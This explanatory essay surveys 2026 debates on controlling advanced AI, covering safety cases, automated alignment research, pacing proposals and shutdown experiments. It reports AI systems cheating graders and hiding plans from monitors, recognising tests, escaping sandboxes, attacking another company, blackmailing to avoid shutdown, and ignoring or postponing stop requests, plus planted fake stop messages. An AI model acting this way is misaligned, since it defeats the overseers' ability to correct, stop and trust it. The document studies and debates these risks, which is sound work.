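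Monitors work better when a model writes down its reasoning candidly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this quality monitorability and gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat before it cheats. OpenAI also trains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without live internet access, and it relies more on alignment once employees and customers give the models wider access.

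### Safety cases

A developer with several imperfect safeguards still has to decide whether they are enough together. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

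The main claim in a safety case might be that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. That claim could rest on three others: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice if it did, and staff would stop it in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox. Reviewers can then challenge a particular claim, and the developer has to show that the run is safe instead of waiting for others to show that it is dangerous.

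On 28 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI was already putting these rules into practice internally:

- Someone outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond.
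- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If a new discovery undermines the case, the company has a plan ready to pause every affected run.
- After a serious incident, the company publishes what its investigation found.

Giving each reviewer a veto is stronger than a majority vote, because one worried person can stop a training run. But every reviewer with a veto works for the company that wants the run to continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

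OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. A safety case written the day before that happened could have claimed in good faith that the model was isolated. It wouldn't have prevented the access, but it would have shown afterwards which other runs depended on the same claim.

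### Letting AI do the alignment research

If AI speeds up the work of making models more capable, human safety researchers may not keep up. Leike therefore wants to first build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning a superintelligence. That model would then help align its successors.

The best evidence for this idea is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about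 half an hour on one chip, saw its scores and tried again. A separate Claude monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues measured success on three to five tests per failure, using the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

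The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted). Results for all ten failures also improved on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to beat particular tests.

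The comparison with people is weaker, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct one. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, a problem the researchers might have fixed if they had seen their results.

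Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a reported result. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

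In a test closer to Leike's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. Sonnet 5 had also used Petri to choose its methods, so its score may overstate how well they work.

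The study shows that AI can search for a fix once people have defined a failure and built a way to measure it, but some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. They chose this kind of work partly because a test decides whether a fix succeeds. When people have to judge the research themselves, they could miss an automated researcher's mistakes, and supervising a system beyond human understanding would involve a lot of research of that kind.

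### Proposals to slow down

Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reported that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and also supported giving independent evaluators access. An evaluator inside a company could in principle see problems during training, months before outsiders could test the finished model.

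The second step raises a problem under competition law because regulators might treat an agreement to slow down as collusion, so Amodei wants a waiver. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says companies can slow down without anyone's approval and regards appeals to government as requests for protection from competitors. He is right that any company may slow itself down, but Anthropic had already argued in June that a company acting alone would mainly change who was ahead, and had called for a way to verify that everyone had slowed down together.

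Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, summarises an essay in which the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes pacing AI progress so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. People would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and the misaligned systems would never become capable enough to endanger the world. Barak wants people to remain in charge throughout, and thinks they will quickly lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz objects that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. The plan also assumes that people can tell which systems are aligned, since otherwise they could end up relying on a misaligned system to monitor the others.

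Much of the concern about pace focuses on recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. OpenAI similarly says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

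Both statements allow a great deal of automation short of full autonomy. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision, up from almost none in February, and the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). If a hundred people supervised those agents full time, each would oversee 300, so much depends on what Anthropic's statement means by "meaningful".

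On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing a legal speed limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, during which people could study the model before it is used to help build the next one.

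A wait like this has more effect as development gets faster. If a generation takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by 75%, to 210 days. If automation cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle from 10 days to 100. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would lengthen it to only 24. However, older models could keep working during the wait, and someone would have to decide whether an experiment counted as safety work.

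OpenAI published its own plan the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. The plan builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

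The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers could also use a better harness to get around a perplexity threshold or a cap on training. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

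### Pauses and releases

Developers have already slowed some of their own work. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and again after the network escape in September. Anthropic announced its latest delays in Amodei's November essay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the delay that affects customers most directly.

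| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, by mid-August | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from late September | IT之家 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it meets the company's safety standards | OpenAI |
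| Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Freedom Bunker |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Freedom Bunker |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a finished product is expensive, so this is better evidence of restraint than a statement of principle. Anthropic's training delay is also notable because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

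OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reported.

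The pauses show that companies will accept delays of weeks for safety. Competitors kept releasing models, however, so the pauses are not evidence that the whole field has slowed down. Each company also decides for itself when to resume, and thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

### Christiano's objection

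Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he argued that the fixes developers rely on are promising but partial. According to a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, he reasons that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and developers cannot yet rely on any available fix.

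Penalising a model for cheating can teach it to avoid detection. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 training tasks and the grader catches 80. Training penalises those 80 and rewards the 20 that got through. The model may learn to be honest, but it may also learn to cheat only in ways the grader misses. In both cases the detected cheating rate falls from 8% to nearly zero, so the developer cannot tell from that rate which has happened.

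To address part of this problem, OpenAI recommends in its guidelines that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Chen and colleagues also reduced reward hacking on tests the agents had never seen. But Christiano's objection concerns what happens when developers keep training for high scores, and they did not test whether their fixes would last under such training.

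Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people couldn't stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, since he doesn't expect them to take the fastest route, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies.

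Christiano says this estimate is subjective, because there is no quantitative model of a takeover and there are no similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. Other specialists reach very different numbers. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Christiano's. Christiano's number is the considered opinion of someone who knows the methods well, and his argument about training doesn't depend on it.

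Christiano's main disagreement with Garriga-Alonso is about whether progress will stay smooth. He expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two. A developer that now has months to learn from each model might then have only weeks, and each new model might differ more from the last. The step-by-step approach could fail under those conditions even if it had worked for every model so far.

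Christiano therefore wants developers to slow down before they reach that point. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarizes an interview in which he called for a pause in progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. He thinks a later pause would be much harder to sustain, because if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that someone would leak or steal the system, or the techniques for building it, during the delay.

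## The view that ordinary engineering and institutions are enough

Christiano and the developers he criticises agree that safety depends heavily on what training does to a model's goals. Sceptics think this overstates the importance of what happens inside the model. People keep cars, power stations and bank transfers under control with inspections, passwords, insurance and lawsuits, and the sceptics expect similar methods to work for AI if companies and governments use them.

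The most influential statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, though in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the picture of it as a separate species that might surpass its makers. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

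### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear as a causal chain in which AI capabilities keep growing, greater capabilities give AI systems more power (the ability to change their surroundings), and enough power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely. In their account, people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping capable systems from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

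K. Ramarao Kanneganti, an engineer interviewed in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, similarly distinguishes between giving an agent information and giving it authority. A model that analyses a bank transaction needs much less supervision than one that can authorise a transfer, even if both use the same weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools, and AI is another such tool. Chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor believe few important tasks are like this. Where machines must react faster than people can, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic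 tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system.

They make this testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to refute. They don't count experiments in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. An experiment in which subjects were persuaded to seriously harm themselves would be unethical.

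Their comparison also assumes that the people in charge have AI helpers they can trust. Aguirre's chief executive, whose staff work a hundred times faster than she does, would need an AI system to choose what she sees, and she might be unable to tell whether it chose well. The dispute is therefore largely about how much supervision work will resemble chess.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and that it isn't obvious what they would move to once machines did mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does, much as factory workers now monitor machines.

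### Slow adoption

Institutions need time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they will have decades. A new method has to become a product, and then people have to change how they work before they benefit much from it. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. AI has also progressed more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

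Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, so the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 does not refute it. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about the economy. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, who had seemed vulnerable to automation.

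The essay's May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to Thompson, who is more worried about safety. It acknowledges that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption. AI companies are another exception. Anthropic's heavy use of agents for research and engineering shows how fast adoption can be where people use the most capable models first. Average growth figures are little help in judging either case.

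### Control from outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes: aligning the model so that it makes safe decisions by itself, and having a person approve everything it does. They expect human approval of every action to fail in most settings, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful rival. Most of the methods they prefer come from cybersecurity and accident prevention.

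Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher quoted in The New Indian Express, gives an example to which these methods apply. A company tells an agent to reduce its computing costs, and the agent shuts down systems the company needs. Several ordinary precautions would help:

- Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task requires, so it might read every bill but be unable to touch the machines that serve customers.
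- The company keeps each machine's data for a week after a shutdown, so staff can reverse a mistake.
- A circuit breaker suspends the agent if it switches off more than five machines in an hour.
- An auditor later compares what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

None of these measures depends on knowing the agent's goals. They would work equally well if the agent had misunderstood its instructions or someone had hijacked it.

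Companies also need a reason to take such precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets often supply one, and that regulation should fill the gaps. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and they think safety was part of the reason. But the sample is small, and crashes are easy to trace to a company. Their opposite case is social media, where people still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms cause, and neither markets nor regulators have done much about them. Harm from AI agents could follow either pattern, depending partly on whether companies keep good logs and let outsiders see them.

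Their other main recommendation is resilience, which means limiting the damage from an attack or accident whatever its source. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can block fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They prefer resilience to restricting which models companies may release. In the May essay they estimate that, even with restrictions, similar capabilities would become widely available within a few months, partly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

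Attackers and defenders have had access to the same powerful tools before. Programs that search automatically for security flaws are freely available and have outperformed people for years, yet defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the coordination that resilience requires. This weakens the claim that ordinary institutions are enough, because the claim depends on institutions doing work they have so far neglected.

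### LeCun on intelligence and survival

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disputes the idea that capable machines will want to resist people. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Animals have that drive because evolution favoured it. Machines did not evolve this way, so in their view machines will not acquire the drive simply by becoming more intelligent.

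LeCun's argument is a good answer to the fear that intelligence itself makes machines hostile, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell raised this in a public exchange with him in 2019, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought designers would be foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

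LeCun's later paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design that could contain such safeguards. The machine would predict the results of its possible actions and score them partly by built-in costs that training cannot change. Today's language models have no comparable component. Before Cullen and colleagues retrained one of them, Qwen3-8B, it often chose to pay for a later shutdown. It had no evolved survival instinct, but it could have copied human attitudes from its training data or inferred that running longer would earn more.

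LeCun also argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little of what a child learns by watching and handling objects. He adds that their mistakes accumulate. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, it completes n steps correctly with this probability:

P = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% error rate per step, the model completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time and 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them, whereas an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Even if LeCun is right about language models, he expects other designs to reach human level eventually, so his argument is a reason to expect a delay rather than to think control will be easy.

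### Misbehaviour without rogue machines

Some 2026 essays apply the sceptical view to the July attack on Hugging Face. One, in the Breakthrough Journal, is by two environmental policy writers who claim no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that OpenAI's agents acted of their own volition, and attribute the attack to conditions that people could have changed. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, so the agents learned to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured sandbox, with the safeguards from its commercial products switched off.

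As Christiano's objection to penalising cheating suggests, however, a fault can have an ordinary cause and still be very hard to fix.

The essay in the Breakthrough Journal calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to hack. But if misalignment means doing something the developer did not want, it covers both models without contradiction. The essay is more convincing in arguing that alignment with humanity as a whole is hard to define when people disagree about so much, including whether machines should kill in war.

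They also compare the incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits so that engineers can find its faults. They say every high-profile incident involved a model in training and under test. The coding system that wiped a company's production database is a counterexample, although the company recovered easily. The comparison also works only if the test is isolated, and OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

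Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay in Noema. They argue that the idea of a rogue superintelligence contradicts itself. It requires a machine with general intelligence that still carries out a command literally when the results are absurd. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would reconsider the command. They think language models can't do this because the models continue a story from within and cannot detect that it has stopped making sense. On this view, the models' misbehaviour shows how limited their generality is.

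The argument depends on a demanding definition of general intelligence. A system can be very good at finding security flaws in unfamiliar software without evaluating whether it should look for them. If Archer and Suhendra are right that models cannot question a bad plan, people have more reason to restrict what a capable model can access, because the model will not stop by itself.

### The charge of distraction

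Some critics argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the companies responsible. A column in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, points out that people gave these systems their permissions and operating conditions. It argues that saying an agent has "gone rogue" presents a failure of design or supervision as the machine's doing, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. After President Trump told the United Nations that he preferred to call frontier AI "super intelligence", Sinha argued in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) that such terms misdirect public concern and distort regulation.

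The ITWeb column also warns of regulatory capture, in which oversight serves the firms it should scrutinise. A company that claims to be building something extraordinary can present itself as an indispensable adviser on how to govern it, and so influence which dangers officials discuss without writing any rules itself. Insecure products, surveillance and data centres' use of electricity and water may then get less attention. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* also blames journalists for assuming that the people who build AI must know best. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who says the news media either ignore critical voices or put them in a "sceptics box".

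These are good reasons to be careful about who advises governments, but they don't show that the warnings are false. Some of the warnings also go against the industry's interests. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, which would destroy the business plans of the largest AI companies. ITWeb's columnist asks for independent testing, incident reports and clear authority to stop a launch, all of which would also help against loss of control. A separate complaint is that safety rules protect large firms from smaller competitors, but whether they do depends on what the rules require.

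### Testing the sceptics' predictions

If the sceptics are right, failures should become rarer when companies correct an agent's permissions and instructions. Harm should also depend more on what people connect a system to than on how capable it is. Researchers could test this by running the same model with broad and narrow permissions, and by giving models of different ability the same permissions.

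A hypothetical example shows why the results might be hard to separate. An agent runs 100,000 tasks and tries to leave its sandbox in one of every 1,000, or 100 times in total. If the sandbox stops 99% of attempts, the agent escapes once on average. A better sandbox that stops 99.99% reduces the expected number of escapes to 0.01, as the sceptics predict. But if a more capable model can get past the original sandbox half the time, it escapes 50 times on average without being given any new permissions. Harm still depends on access in this example, but the model gained that access through its greater capability.

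Real incidents give each side some support. The deleted database and OpenAI's network escape in September both involved access that a careful engineer could have removed. But The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that some days after the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator access to one of the same company's research clusters, along with the credentials for its security monitoring tool. This doesn't refute the prediction, since the company may not yet have fixed its permissions. Clear instructions alone do not seem to be enough, because GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's tests.

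Models that recognise tests are a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. In their 2025 essay, they argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, so an AI that took orders too literally would fail early. But GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests, and a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested could pass the early stages. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, but detection would have to improve as quickly as the models do.

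The sceptics are right that a machine doesn't need ambitions to cause harm, but this also means that a lack of ambition doesn't guarantee that people can stop it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about 10% of the machines on the internet in 1988. The worm was a short program that copied itself without understanding what it was doing. The Foundation argues that institutions learned from the accident and prepared for deliberate attacks. They could do so because the damage was limited and the worm did not adapt to their response.

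Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say the speed of improvement in cybersecurity surprised them because they had underestimated how uneven AI progress is. These are substantial concessions, because their original essay treated deployment as the main source of risk and relied on companies' incentives to be careful.

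They still think money will do more good spent on outside controls than on alignment, and that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they no longer expect existing methods to be enough for more capable agents. They call for research into new controls, practical tools, organisational standards and legal liability for companies whose agents do harm. Their position is now closer to that of developers who want to improve safeguards with each generation, although they rely more on law and management.

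They see the incidents as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only agents that people caught, so it would leave out any that hid their traces well.

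## Do today's systems stay within the limits set for them?

People who disagree about the prospects for controlling AI can still count how often current systems ignore an order to stop or do something their instructions forbid. Counting is easy in experiments, where researchers choose the situations and the number of trials, but those situations are artificial. Incidents outside experiments involve real companies and damage, though usually nobody knows how many similar runs passed without trouble.

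### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, ran what Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive experiment on this question. Its researchers gave 13 leading models maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

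In those runs, nobody had told the models to accept a shutdown. When the user's prompt told them to, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling the model that the rule outranked every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

Where developers put the instruction to allow shutdown also matters. They usually write standing rules into the system prompt, hidden text that is supposed to take priority over anything the user types. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, cites a finding that putting the instruction there made most models more likely to resist shutdown. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will give the system prompt its intended priority.

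Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained the results better than a drive to survive. They read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's environment and found that the model often treated the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained that they could comply by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, which should have made a model trying to survive more likely to resist.

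A general survival drive is therefore an unlikely explanation for what Palisade saw, but instrumental convergence does not require one. A model that keeps itself running because it has maths problems left to solve behaves like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. If one clear sentence reliably overrides this tendency, operators have an easy fix, but they have to foresee every situation where they will need it.

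Thorstad also argues against drawing large conclusions because Palisade's models were not doing anything harmful, the study used only one task, and the resistance came mostly from Grok 4. He is right that a maths quiz reveals little about behaviour in a catastrophe. But his point about Grok 4 applies only to the runs with an explicit instruction. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

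A better-known test from 2025 is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Uuk and colleagues note that the researchers tried such scenarios on 16 major models, but designed them so that a model could preserve its goal only by doing harm. The models may have been solving the problem they were given, as they would in an exam.

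*The Law of Stop* similarly objects that shutdown studies in general use stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody has base rates from real use. These studies show that resistance to shutdown is possible, but not that it is common.

### Stop requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, deals with some of these objections. A stop message can come from an operator or from an attacker who has planted it in a file, so a model that obeys every such message is easy to sabotage. The researchers therefore gave models a tool that checks a cryptographic signature to establish whether a request is genuine. The team includes Thornley, who proposed training agents not to care when they are shut down.

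Biyani and colleagues used recordings of agents working on 100 tasks from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and of 50 sessions in which developers worked with AI. They cut each recording at ten points, inserted each of six stop requests at each point, and recorded what seven newer models did next, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

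Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions, or about 1,200 times in all. Before adding the signature tool, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version on the two benchmarks, with 300 tests per model on each. They also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. The correct response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

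| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature tool | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

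Without the verification tool, models that obey genuine stop requests more often also tend to obey fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored genuine requests but stopped for most of the fake ones, while Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the tool, Fable 5 complied with every genuine request on this benchmark. Much of the apparent resistance in tests without verification may therefore be reasonable suspicion, and developers can remove a good part of it with ordinary cryptography.

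In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown, then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. It had been warned about its budget and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures were more innocent. In 18.5% of those from the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

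An operator can resend a failed request, but this is less reliable than the average failure rate suggests, because failures cluster. If 1.9% of requests failed at random, two in a row would fail only about once in 2,800 attempts. But Qwen ignored 21.6% of requests that came early in Terminal-Bench tasks and 2.9% of those that came late, while DeepSeek got worse towards the end of SWE-bench tasks. Whatever leads a model to ignore the first request will probably lead it to ignore the second. Failures are also easy to miss, because in 77% of those in the tests without the tool, the model kept working without registering a refusal or a request for more time.

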